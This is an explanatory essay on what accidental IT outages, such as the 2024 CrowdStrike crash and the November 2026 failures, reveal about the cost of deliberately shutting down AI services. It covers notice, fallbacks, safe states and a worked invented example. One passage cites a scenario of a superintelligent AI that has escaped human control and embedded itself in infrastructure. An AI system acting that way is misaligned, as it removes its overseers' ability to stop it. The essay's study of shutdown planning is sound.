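# What accidental IT outages do and do not show about a planned shutdown of AI systems

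## The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024 and the question it raises about AI

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals lost access to patient records, and the emergency telephone number stopped working in Alaska. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but some customers needed days to recover.

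The crash has since become a standard example in arguments about whether society could switch off its AI systems if it ever had to. Some people conclude that it couldn't, because if one bad file can stop airlines and hospitals for a day, losing a technology as widely used as AI would be unbearable. Others point out that the planes flew again and the hospitals reopened, and conclude that society would cope. Both sides treat the accident as evidence of how a planned shutdown would go, but whether it can serve as that depends a good deal on what broke.

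### How one file stopped 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which companies install on their computers to detect and block attacks. Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each computer, monitors what other programs do. Some of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because from there it can observe and block activity anywhere on the machine. It also loads early in start-up, so that it is in place before any malicious program can run. However, a failure in the kernel brings down the whole computer, whereas a failure in an ordinary program closes only that program.

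CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. New versions of the sensor go out in stages, and customers can choose to stay a version or two behind. Small configuration files, which CrowdStrike calls channel files, go out several times a day to help the sensor recognise the latest attack techniques. In July 2024 customers had no control over the timing of these files, and CrowdStrike sent them to everyone at once. In an essay published by USENIX, the computing association, an engineer writes that a gradual rollout leaves some customers unprotected against a new attack for longer, but that a fault this severe usually shows up within minutes, so even a short delay would have made the updates much safer.

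CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a miscount in a feature added in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse "named pipes", which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. The new detection template had 21 fields to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule that CrowdStrike tested or released had a wildcard in the 21st field, and a wildcard accepts anything without looking up the value. On 19 July the company released two more rules in Channel File 291, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The file passed validation because CrowdStrike had set its validation software to expect 21 inputs as well. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

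CrowdStrike released the faulty version of Channel File 291 at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). Only Windows machines that downloaded the file between those times could crash. Macs and Linux machines do not use the file and were not affected.

Withdrawing the file kept it from crashing more computers but did little for those that already had it on disk. Each time such a computer restarted, the sensor loaded, read the file and crashed Windows again, usually before the computer could fetch the corrected version, so somebody had to repair it by hand. *The biggest-ever global outage*, an article in Gergely's newsletter for software engineers, lists the steps: starting the computer in safe mode, finding the file, deleting it and restarting. This takes minutes on one laptop, but one administrator posted a picture of 120 laptops awaiting repair, out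 of 2,000. Microsoft released a recovery tool the day after the crash, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques two days later, on 22 July.

### Scale, losses and recovery

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the crash affected 8.5 million machines, less than one percent of all Windows computers. It still did a lot of damage because CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations, many of which run critical services. Airlines, banks, hospitals, broadcasters, shops and emergency services lost machines on the same morning.

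The best available loss estimate is $5.4 billion, from *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) by Parametrix, which sells insurance against IT outages. The figure covers only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and excludes Microsoft. Parametrix modeled the losses rather than adding up reported ones. It tracks the service status of some 6,000 technology businesses, including many in the Fortune 500, and has long-term data on cloud service performance. It judged that the crash had disrupted 124 of the 499 companies, then used its model to estimate their lost revenue and extra expenses, as the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) breaks down the estimate by sector, including $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in banking, about $860 million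 across six airlines, and $36 million in manufacturing, the sector with the largest revenue.

One company's accounts allow a rough check of Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate. Delta Air Lines told investors that the crash would cost it $380 million in revenue and about $170 million in reimbursements and crew costs, but save it $50 million in fuel, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The net loss of about $500 million is well over half of what Parametrix's model assigned to all six airlines together. Both figures could be right, because Delta was an extreme case, but Delta was also preparing to sue and had no reason to understate its losses. Parametrix's estimate leaves out smaller companies, governments, most of the world outside the United States, and the losses of firms that depended on the ones that failed. The rating agency Fitch reported market estimates of insured losses worldwide in the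 mid to high single-digit billions of dollars, several times the insured part of Parametrix's total. Nobody has measured the true cost, but it was probably well above $5.4 billion.

Recovery times are better documented, at least for hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) has a baseline from before the crash because the team was already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware attacks. Of 2,232 American hospitals with usable data, 759 showed disruptions on 19 July. Among the disruptions that the main scan could time, 58 percent ended within six hours and about 8 percent lasted more than two days. The scans could detect that a system had stopped responding, but not whether nurses had found a way round it or whether any patient came to harm. The team could tie only 239 of the 1,098 failed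 services directly to patient care, and more than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to it (donation pages, for instance) or impossible to identify.

Insurance Journal's *Delta Rejects CrowdStrike Criticism, Sees $500 Million Hit From Cyber Outage* (2024) reports that disruption at the other major American carriers subsided the day after the crash, while Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The same faulty file had hit the whole industry, so the difference between one day and five has to come from the airlines' own systems, staffing and organization of their operations.

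CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that, across all the company's customers, more than 97 percent of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, compared with the week before the crash. These percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so they measure how close the whole fleet was to normal, not the share of broken machines that staff had repaired.

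### Why people cite it in arguments about AI

The crash was not an AI failure. The faulty content was a list of patterns for Falcon to match, and it contained a kind of error that a programmer in the 1970s would have recognized. Falcon does contain machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike states that the faulty content was "separate and distinct" from them.

People cite it anyway because of how the damage spread. A few weeks after the crash, Just Security's *Our Lives Depend on the Cloud. Now What?* (2024) called it a harbinger. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold roughly two-thirds of the global cloud-computing market and are building much of the AI industry on top of it. A small mistake at any of them could spread as far as CrowdStrike's did. By 2026 the worry had extended to deliberate shutdowns. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio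 warns that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the business processes built on it "could be disrupted overnight". But on the day of the CrowdStrike crash, Ryanair boarded its passengers from paper lists, and the USENIX essay takes this as a sign that organisations can often do quite a lot without their usual systems, provided they have prepared.

Both sides tend to overlook a gap in the analogy, however. On 19 July, customers lost the use of Windows but hardly lost Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software. CrowdStrike's chief executive wrote that day that the company's own systems were operating normally. If Falcon had merely stopped working, airlines would have kept flying with less secure computers, and few passengers would have noticed. Switching off an AI service in a distant data centre is closer to that milder event, because people's own computers would keep working and only the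 work routed through the AI would stop. That could be very little work or a whole department's output, and the CrowdStrike crash doesn't show which.

Parametrix similarly advised its fellow insurers not to rely on the crash alone when they model a cloud failure. Hospitals use CrowdStrike heavily and suffered badly, but they are less exposed in the firm's analyses of failures at the big cloud providers. The ranking of sectors by loss should not be applied to AI either, because the sectors that lost most in July 2024 were the ones that had installed Falcon, and the heaviest users of AI may be quite different companies.

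Outages were in the news again in November 2026. Microsoft 365, the email and office service, was down for almost 24 hours from 12 November. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase delayed payments and United Airlines delayed flights on 16 November, as Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* records, and on 17 November there were failures at Apple, Marriott and a classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA). The government saw no sign that these were connected, according to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, and Microsoft denied that AI had caused its outage. Where AI did play a part, it was indirect. AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language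 behind much of the web, and the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's failure on the rush to patch them. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* argued that AI may have prevented something worse, while Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?* (2026) used the same outages to call for a freeze on the development of the most capable systems. Members of Congress had already introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would oblige developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that threaten catastrophic damage. A law of that kind raises the converse question of what would break if AI were shut down.

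### Outages, shutdowns and the terms for comparing them

An outage is an interruption of a service that nobody chose and that its operator is trying to end. The Microsoft 365 failure is a clear example. A defect that Microsoft had introduced in July lay dormant for more than three months. It was triggered when extra traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, arrived while about 14 percent of server capacity was offline. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers at the affected gateway had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Engineers worked through the night to restore them, but servers that came back failed again under a backlog of requests. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes a five-step repair for every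 server, including two restarts. A service that runs in data centres can therefore also be slow to restore, even though nobody has to go from desk to desk.

A deliberate shutdown means switching off a running AI service on purpose. A planned shutdown is announced early enough to prepare for, while an emergency shutdown comes with little or no warning. An emergency shutdown has already happened. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that in June 2026 a US government order led the developer Anthropic to cut off its model Claude Fable 5 for everyone, without any warning to users in Britain.

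An outage can be partly accidental and partly deliberate. The FAA's outage on 13 November began when excess traffic overwhelmed old network equipment and the data reaching controllers became unreliable. Controllers then shut down the affected systems as a precaution, as The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) reports, and the agency ordered aircraft that had not yet taken off to stay on the ground. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air then. Controllers brought them down safely with the radio and radar that still worked, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Officials chose to halt departures because they thought it safer than letting more planes take off with bad data. The day's cancellations (9,132 by one count, about 12,460 by another) include effects of both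 the accidental fault and the deliberate halt, as well as some cancellations unrelated to either.

CrowdStrike's customers had no notice, which is the time between learning that a service will stop and its stopping. People mostly use notice to arrange a fallback, which is a way of keeping a task going without the service, such as an older model, simpler software or manual work. Ryanair's paper lists were a fallback. A substitute is another service, still running, that users can move to. When the Microsoft failure disrupted some British police forces' email and online reporting, police chiefs told people with urgent concerns to use a substitute, the telephone. Someone has to prepare a fallback in advance, whereas a substitute only has to be running. Similar services can fail together, though, and Insider.gr's *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini* reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok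 all failed at overlapping times on 3 September 2026.

Coverage is the share of providers and copies of a technology that a stop reaches. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* distinguishes between stopping one's own AI service and stopping every copy of a model elsewhere, which are often conflated in talk of a "kill switch". A company can stop its own service from its data centres, but stopping every copy is much harder with an open-weight model, whose files are published so that anybody with suitable hardware can run it. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro that AI also runs on phones, laptops and private networks, and that anyone who wanted to shut it all down would first have to find it.

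Pausing the training of new models and delaying a release are also often called shutdowns, but they should be treated separately. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in the most advanced AI work so that safety research could catch up. *What is a kill switch* (2026), in The Indian Express, discusses his proposal alongside plans for an emergency off switch. A slowdown in development takes nothing away from people who already use AI, because existing models keep running. Its downside is that improvements arrive late or not at all. Outages can't measure that loss, because they are evidence only about the removal of something people already rely on.

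### Five properties to compare

One stop can differ from another in at least five ways that affect how much harm it does or how long it lasts. The table compares the CrowdStrike crash and the FAA's halt with a planned shutdown of AI.

| Property | CrowdStrike crash, July 2024 | FAA ground stop, November 2026 | Planned shutdown of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: did anyone choose the stop? | No | Nobody chose the fault; officials chose to halt departures | Yes |
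| Notice | None | Minutes at most | Days, months or longer |
| Duration | Hours for many victims, five days at Delta | Just over four hours, then days of backlog | Whatever the people in charge decide, possibly with no end date |
| Coverage | Under one percent of Windows machines, all at one vendor's customers | All departures except critical military, police and emergency flights | Anything from one model to every provider |
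| Who wants the service back? | Everyone, including the vendor | Everyone, once it was safe | Many users, but not the people who ordered the stop |

Outages are nearly always unintended, unannounced, fairly short, and limited to one vendor or system, but a shutdown of AI could combine these properties differently. An emergency shutdown would be as sudden as the CrowdStrike crash but deliberate, and a planned one might last no longer than the crash did. An outage should do more harm than a planned shutdown of the same length and coverage, because it comes without notice. It should do less harm than a long shutdown of every provider, because it is short and competitors keep running. The $5.4 billion estimate, even if it were exact, would therefore be neither an upper nor a lower limit on the cost of switching off AI.

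The last row of the table is most often missing from arguments based on outages. In July 2024 everyone responding to the crash was trying to restore the affected systems. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and worked with its rivals Amazon and Google on the response. Within a day or so of the crash, an independent developer named Adam Demasi built a repair tool that fits on a USB stick. After a deliberate shutdown, people would have the same skill and goodwill, but some of it would go into getting around the shutdown.

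## How an outage can be used to estimate the cost of a shutdown

People who argue from outages to shutdowns rarely spell out how they get from one to the other. The argument needs three premises:

1. Losses in an outage measure how much people depend on the service.
2. A shutdown takes away the same kind of service.
3. Losses grow in proportion to the length of the stop and its coverage.

If all three are true, anyone can estimate the cost of a shutdown by multiplying the cost of an outage. For example, switching off every vendor for a year would cost 1,460 times as much (4 × 365) as a one-day failure of a vendor with a quarter of the market. Shortly after the CrowdStrike crash, the AI researcher Gary Marcus made a rough estimate of this kind, telling Business Insider that a similar failure in AI would have ten times the impact. Someone who expects a shutdown to cost little can use the same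 method, starting from an outage that hardly anyone noticed.

### Opposed readings of outages

Some writers think stopping AI would be ruinous once enough depends on it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, an article on international law, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) imagine a future superintelligent system that has escaped human control and runs inside power grids, communication networks and the global financial system. They write that shutting it down "may not be possible without incurring civilizational-disrupting costs", but they don't estimate those costs. California's legislators had a milder worry. Their bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown and to consider whether using it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

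Others reach a similar conclusion from the CrowdStrike crash. Marcus asked on X, "what on earth makes you think we are ready for AGI?", meaning AI with human-level abilities. The Irish Times (2024) warned that a comparable event in AI "could be far more significant and far harder to fix". Skidelsky (2024), in *Letter to the TLS on AI 22nd of July*, moved from the crash to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which people depend on a machine for everything and civilisation ends when it breaks down. This takes premise 3 to its extreme by reasoning from a few days without some computers to the permanent loss of all of them.

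Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, thinks most companies could still run their main software without AI. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* summarises his view that AI is "still usually an accelerator rather than a core component of application functionality". He would have companies restore their critical services first after a failure. But he warns that companies planning to rely deeply on AI have few ways to keep it running when an outside provider fails. Charlie Dai of Forrester, another research firm, instead thinks companies increasingly depend on AI to operate. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* takes its title from what he said after ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed on 3 September 2026.

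People who argue that society copes with outages usually point to how little happened in earlier ones. In October 2025 a fault at an Amazon data centre in Virginia disrupted an estimated 1,000 companies, including Slack, Zoom and Venmo. ChatGPT also went down that day, and Amazon had fixed the fault by late afternoon American time. The Irish Times' *The internet broke again and we all shrugged* (2025) observed that "No aircraft fell from the skies". The columnist thought it reasonable to shrug off an occasional day without some websites, but doubted that it would still be reasonable once AI is part of everything.

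Druzin and colleagues describe a power grid that AI controls, while Yu describes ordinary business software in 2026, so their views conflict less than they seem to and could both be right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) comes close to holding both views. It says that disabling AI that finance, medicine or logistics rely on "may cause substantial disruption", but that independent fallbacks, people who have kept their expertise, and rehearsed transitions would reduce the disruption. The two camps differ on how much work goes through AI and how fast people could get it done some other way. An outage gives some evidence on both questions, though that evidence is harder to interpret than either camp assumes.

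### What a measured loss contains

Premise 1 has scholarly support. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star argued that people often see the true nature and scale of a technology only when it breaks down, and *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites her as a reason to study what happens when workers lose AI. An outage reveals that people depend on something, but it is harder to use an outage to measure how much they depend on it, because the cost to a company includes more than the loss of the service.

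Part of the cost of an outage comes from the lack of warning. When Delta's systems failed in July 2024, it had already sold the tickets and its crews were already on their way to airports. Its costs for reimbursements and crews came largely from cancelling flights at the last minute. With a month's notice, an airline could have sold fewer tickets for those days.

Another part of the cost comes from repair, which took Delta days. An administrator quoted in *On the CrowdStrike Incident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, couldn't start his company's machines in safe mode because their disks were encrypted. The recovery keys were in a service he couldn't log in to, because the login system had crashed too. Sometimes repair is impossible. Alegre (2024), in *Global Microsoft-CrowdStrike Outage Shows How Vulnerable We Are*, describes a 2021 fire at the French hosting company OVHcloud that took 3.6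 million websites offline and permanently destroyed much of the data. The owners of that data continued to suffer losses after their websites were back.

Switching off a working AI service doesn't damage anyone's computer or destroy anyone's data, and the company can avoid much of the surprise by giving notice. The $5.4 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike crash doesn't separate the costs of damage and surprise from the cost of being without the computers. Multiplying it by 365 gives almost $2 trillion a year, but that total includes the costs of being caught unprepared and repairing the same computers, as if they recurred every day.

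Surprise and repair raise the loss measured in an outage above what dependence alone would cause, though other factors lower it. Oh and colleagues asked ten heavy users of AI in South Korea, six of them students, to work for four consecutive days without large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use an LLM, at least five a day, and afterwards gave an interview of about an hour. They knew beforehand that they would be without LLMs, so the study resembles a small planned shutdown.

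Most of what the participants lost would never appear in a company's accounts. They went back to search engines, which they now found laborious, and asked colleagues for help, which embarrassed them, although two of them got better help that way. They also accepted worse work. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided that they didn't have to be perfect. Participants also put things off. The same student said at the end that she should start on the tasks she had been postponing, and another said that she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due that week.

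The researchers selected ten volunteers for their dependence on AI and paid them about $48 each, so the results can't show how much the average worker would lose. But they do show one way a short stop can conceal dependence. People who postpone a task for four days lose almost nothing if the AI comes back on the fifth. If it doesn't come back, they have to do the task without it or give it up.

Workers may also spend part of a shutdown finding ways around it. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied software developers during Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023. They point out that people can easily evade a sudden ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, but that doing so disrupts their work. A drop in output during such a ban therefore reflects both the time developers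 spent restoring their access to ChatGPT and the effects of being without it.

### Losing a function and losing the machine

Premise 2 is weakest for the outage people cite most, the CrowdStrike crash, because it disabled whole computers. A hospital receptionist whose computer crashed that day lost the appointment list, the patient records and email. If the same receptionist loses an AI service that drafts letters, they can still see the appointments and records, but the letters take longer to write. The losses from the crash measure the value of everything a computer does, and drafting letters is only a fraction of that.

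Cloud failures are more like an AI shutdown, but they too disrupt other services. When Amazon's data centre failed in October 2025, its customers' own computers kept working, but the customers lost payment apps and video calls as well as ChatGPT. An estimate of the day's losses would mostly measure the loss of services that an AI shutdown would leave running.

The failures of 3 September 2026 are closer to a planned AI shutdown, because AI services failed for two or three hours while nearly everything else kept running. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) describes how several providers failed at once, leaving fewer alternatives for people who had planned to switch to another model. For estimating the cost of a shutdown, two hours without AI is probably more informative than a day without computers, even though the day without computers did far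 more damage.

Losing the function can be as bad as losing the machine. Suppose an online shop's software sends every order through a model that checks it for fraud, with no alternative route. If the model stops, the shop can't process orders, even though all its computers still work. Todd Thiemann of the research firm Omdia suggests in ITPro that companies identify the "minimum viable company", the set of systems they must restore in order to operate, and consider which AI belongs in it. A model inside a core customer process might belong, but an experimental chatbot for staff would not. Whether premise 2 holds can therefore vary between programs in the same company, depending on what the surrounding software does when the AI fails to answer. A company can find this out, and change it, before anything goes wrong.

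Losing a function can be worse than losing a computer in one respect, because people who relied on the function may be unable to do the work even with a working computer. Ryanair's paper lists worked in July 2024 because the staff still knew their jobs. In the diary study, a junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", because he was used to copying code back and forth between his program and the AI. A student said that she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

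*The enrichment paradox* (2026) builds this concern into a mathematical model of people who lose skills as they delegate more work to AI. The model predicts that if AI were removed, people would not regain those skills in the same way they lost them. According to the paper, current evidence supports the rates of skill loss used in the model, but not yet its larger predictions. If those predictions are right, outages from a few years ago, when more people still remembered how to work without AI, would understate the cost of a shutdown today.

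### Why losses do not grow in a straight line

Premise 3 is stronger than the obvious claim that a longer stop costs more. It implies that the second month costs as much as the first, and that ten vendors going down costs ten times as much as one.

People already use this premise to estimate the cost of deliberate shutdowns of the internet, which governments order during protests or elections. A 2016 method from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, relies on the duration of a shutdown and the number of people affected, according to Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. In other words, it multiplies by time and coverage. The Internet Society (2025) uses a more elaborate model for its NetLoss Calculator. It first estimates statistically how a day of shutdown affects a country's economy, taking account of the fact that shutdowns tend to happen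 at times of unrest. The last step, however, is a plain multiplication:

impact = estimated effect of a day × 100 × size of the economy × number of days × share of shutdowns of that type

The Internet Society illustrates this with a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021. It takes an effect of −0.0000085, an economy of about $10.2 trillion a year (divided by 365), and a type share of 35 percent, and gets a loss of $83,084,456. The same method gives exactly twice that loss for twenty days, and about $3 billion, or 0.03 percent of the economy, for a full year. It is hard to believe that India would lose so little in a year without the internet. The problem comes from extending a daily rate far beyond the length of the shutdowns it came from. The Internet Society chose the effect for illustration and doesn't apply it to a year, so this is not a criticism of its estimates for short shutdowns.

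Research on Italy's ChatGPT ban suggests that the same can happen with AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared developers' output in the four days before the ban with the four days after it began. They found no significant change overall, though less experienced developers did somewhat better. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it ended. They counted the projects, code changes and proposed changes of 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and share code. Compared with users in France and Portugal, users in Italy produced 6.4 percent less during the ban.

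Anyone who scaled up the four-day result would have predicted little or no loss over four weeks. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software development goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so a short window can miss the effect. That's plausible, and it fits the postponed tasks in the diary study. But the comparison is loose because the two teams used different samples and measures, and failing to detect a loss in four days doesn't show that there was none.

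### A formula for the loss, with an invented example

The missing ingredient in all this multiplication is what people do instead. A simple formula includes it:

**daily loss = value of the service × (1 − share replaced)**

The value of the service is what its users would lose in a day if they had no replacement. The share replaced is the fraction of that value they recover through substitutes and fallbacks. The cost of a long stop is the sum of its daily losses, plus the costs of surprise and repair. Those added costs come mostly at the beginning or the end, so multiplying them by the number of days would overstate them.

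An outage shows only the product of a service's value and the share of that value users don't replace. Suppose users lose 40 a day in an outage. The service could be worth 40 a day with none of it replaced, 100 with 60 percent replaced, or 400 with 90 percent replaced. In a shutdown where users could replace only half, they would lose 20 a day in the first case, 50 in the second and 200 in the third. Someone who knows the outage loss but not the share replaced can't tell which case applies.

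This example uses invented numbers. A service is worth 100 a day to its users. During an outage at one vendor, they replace 60 percent of that value, mostly by moving to a competitor, and lose the remaining 40 a day. Scaling that loss up to a year gives 14,600.

Now suppose that every provider stops for a year, after plenty of notice. Users have no competitor to move to, but they have prepared fallbacks that replace 50 percent of the service on the first day. As they get better at working without AI, the share rises evenly to 80 percent by the end of the year. If the same stop comes without notice, they replace only 10 percent on the first day but still reach 80 percent by the end of the year.

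| Stop (invented figures) | Share replaced | Loss on the first day | Average daily loss | Loss over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at one vendor, scaled up | 60% throughout | 40 | 40 | 14,600 |
| Planned stop of every provider | 50%, rising to 80% | 50 | 35 | 12,775 |
| Stop of every provider without notice | 10%, rising to 80% | 90 | 55 | 20,075 |

Scaling up the outage gives a figure that is 1,825 too high for the planned stop of every provider and 5,475 too low for the unannounced one. The unannounced stop costs 7,300 more than the planned one only because it comes without notice. The outage and the service are the same in both comparisons and only the share replaced differs, so no general correction, such as always halving or always doubling the scaled-up figure, would help.

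The planned stop causes a smaller loss over the year, but its first-day loss is still larger than the outage's, at 50 against 40. Its daily loss takes about four months to fall to 40, and its total loss stays above the scaled-up outage's for about eight months. Scaling up the outage would therefore underestimate the loss from a six-month planned stop and overestimate the loss from a twelve-month one. If the unannounced stop continued into a second year with 80 percent replaced, its total would take about nine more months to fall below the scaled-up figure.

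All of this assumes that people get better at doing without the service. They might get worse at it if they spent the first weeks using up finished work and postponing difficult tasks. If the share replaced in the planned stop fell evenly from 50 to 30 percent over the year, the loss would be 21,900, higher than anything in the table, even though the first day's loss would be the same. The example also keeps the value of the service fixed at 100, but a company that reorganised its work might come to need the service less, and one whose competitors abroad kept their AI might need it more.

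## Warning time and prepared fallbacks

In the invented example, notice alone reduced the loss over a year without AI from 20,075 to 12,775, but the size of that reduction was assumed. Notice helps only through what people get done before the service stops, and useful steps can take anywhere from an hour to months.

### What people can do with notice

Suppose an insurance company uses one developer's AI to sort incoming claims, draft letters and flag possible fraud, and the developer announces that the service will stop in three months. The company first has to find everywhere it uses the AI. In ITPro, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises firms to list the critical processes that contain a model, the provider behind each one, and the data and systems connected to it. A complete list is hard to make because the insurer may also have bought software that calls the same model internally.

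The insurer may use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email and databases, and the agent may be partway through hundreds of claims. Staff can then let it finish the short ones, take over the long ones, and stop giving it anything it can't complete in time.

The company can then switch off its uses of AI one at a time, starting with those it needs least. If it first stops using AI to write letters, staff have weeks to get used to writing them while the AI still checks for fraud. An essential service would also have to decide what it must keep going whatever happens. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) proposes a legal duty on hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water. He finds no such duty in existing continuity rules or AI laws.

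Finding people to do the work manually probably requires the most advance warning. The insurer would be hiring claims handlers at the same time as every competitor that used the same AI, and some of its own staff might have forgotten how to assess a claim without it.

Finally, the company can test the replacement by turning the AI off for a morning, seeing what goes wrong, and turning it back on. After the real shutdown it can't turn the AI back on, so mistakes will do more harm. Many companies seem not to have tested even switching an AI agent off, which is much easier than working without one. Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it benefits from a worrying figure.

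### Stopping in the right order

An insurer could survive getting the order of these steps slightly wrong, but a chemical plant might not. A running reactor keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and Perez explains that an abrupt halt can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Operators therefore follow a sequence that engineers worked out in advance. In a reactor that gives off heat, for instance, they would normally stop the feed first and leave the cooling on until the contents are cold. If they turned off the cooling while the feed was still running, the reactor could explode.

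The sequence ends in a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm. Plants also have sensors, control logic and valves that automatically bring the process to its safe state when a reading crosses a set limit. Engineers commonly design this protection so that a loss of power has the same effect.

A system can be stopped and still be unsafe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

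An AI service that only answers questions is close to a safe state as soon as it stops answering, at least if nobody urgently needs the answer, but an agent may not be in a safe state when its model stops. A separate program carries out the model's instructions, often on another company's servers. Perez points out that if the developer stops the model, this program can keep running with instructions it has already received, and the messages, orders and database changes it has made remain. If the insurer's agent stops after paying a claim but before recording the payment, a clerk may pay the claim again the next morning. The insurer would do better to stop assigning new tasks, let short ones finish, give staff a list of the rest, and withdraw the agent's passwords before it loses the model.

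Even an order to stop immediately can allow some tasks to finish. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air complete their next planned landing. An emergency shutdown of AI could make a similar exception for tasks that are more dangerous to abandon than to finish. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it never defines the term.

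### What notice is worth in a power cut

Nobody has measured how much advance notice would reduce the losses from an AI shutdown. The closest measurements come from power cuts, some of which are deliberate and whose costs economists have long estimated. Since 2019, Californian power companies have cut off millions of customers during dangerous fire weather to prevent their lines from starting wildfires. Forecasters can predict this weather, so the companies have time to warn people.

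Economists usually express the loss from a power cut as the value of lost load, meaning the cost of each unit of electricity that customers wanted but didn't get. The main estimates in Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), which covers most of Texas, are for an outage on a weekday afternoon with no advance notice. Anyone who applied them to an announced power cut would be including losses caused by the lack of warning.

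Gorman and Callaway (2024), in *Do notifications affect households' willingness to pay to avoid power outages?*, tried to isolate that cost. They asked 2,120 Californian households to imagine two 40-hour outages during the next fire season. They randomly assigned each household to a scenario with no warning, one day's warning or seven days' warning, then asked what monthly fee it would pay for a year to avoid both outages. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups should reflect the warning rather than the kind of household.

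*Investigation of Residential Value of Lost Load* (Matsubara, Mae and Matsuhashi, 2025) surveyed 2,131 households in Japan about a two-hour outage on a summer afternoon. Each household considered both a rolling blackout announced the day before and a sudden outage caused by an earthquake. Each said whether it would pay a given price to keep the power on, then answered again for a higher or lower price depending on its first answer.

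| What households would pay | No notice | One day | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, average per month | $85.74 | $69.91 | $79.52 |
| California, median per month | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Japan, median per outage, without those who declined the service | ¥802 | ¥718 | not asked |
| Japan, median per outage, with those who would not be troubled | ¥222 | ¥98 | not asked |

Gorman and Callaway conclude that notice lowers the amount households offer by 10 to 20 percent, but the effect was not statistically significant. With one day's notice the average fell by 18 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of more than half to a rise of nearly a fifth. The averages depend heavily on a few people who offered hundreds of dollars a month, while the median household offered $10 regardless of warning. Gorman and Callaway suggest that longer notice is worth more, but they find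 this only when they adjust for the size of electricity bills. In the unadjusted averages, seven days' notice lowered the amount less than one day's notice did.

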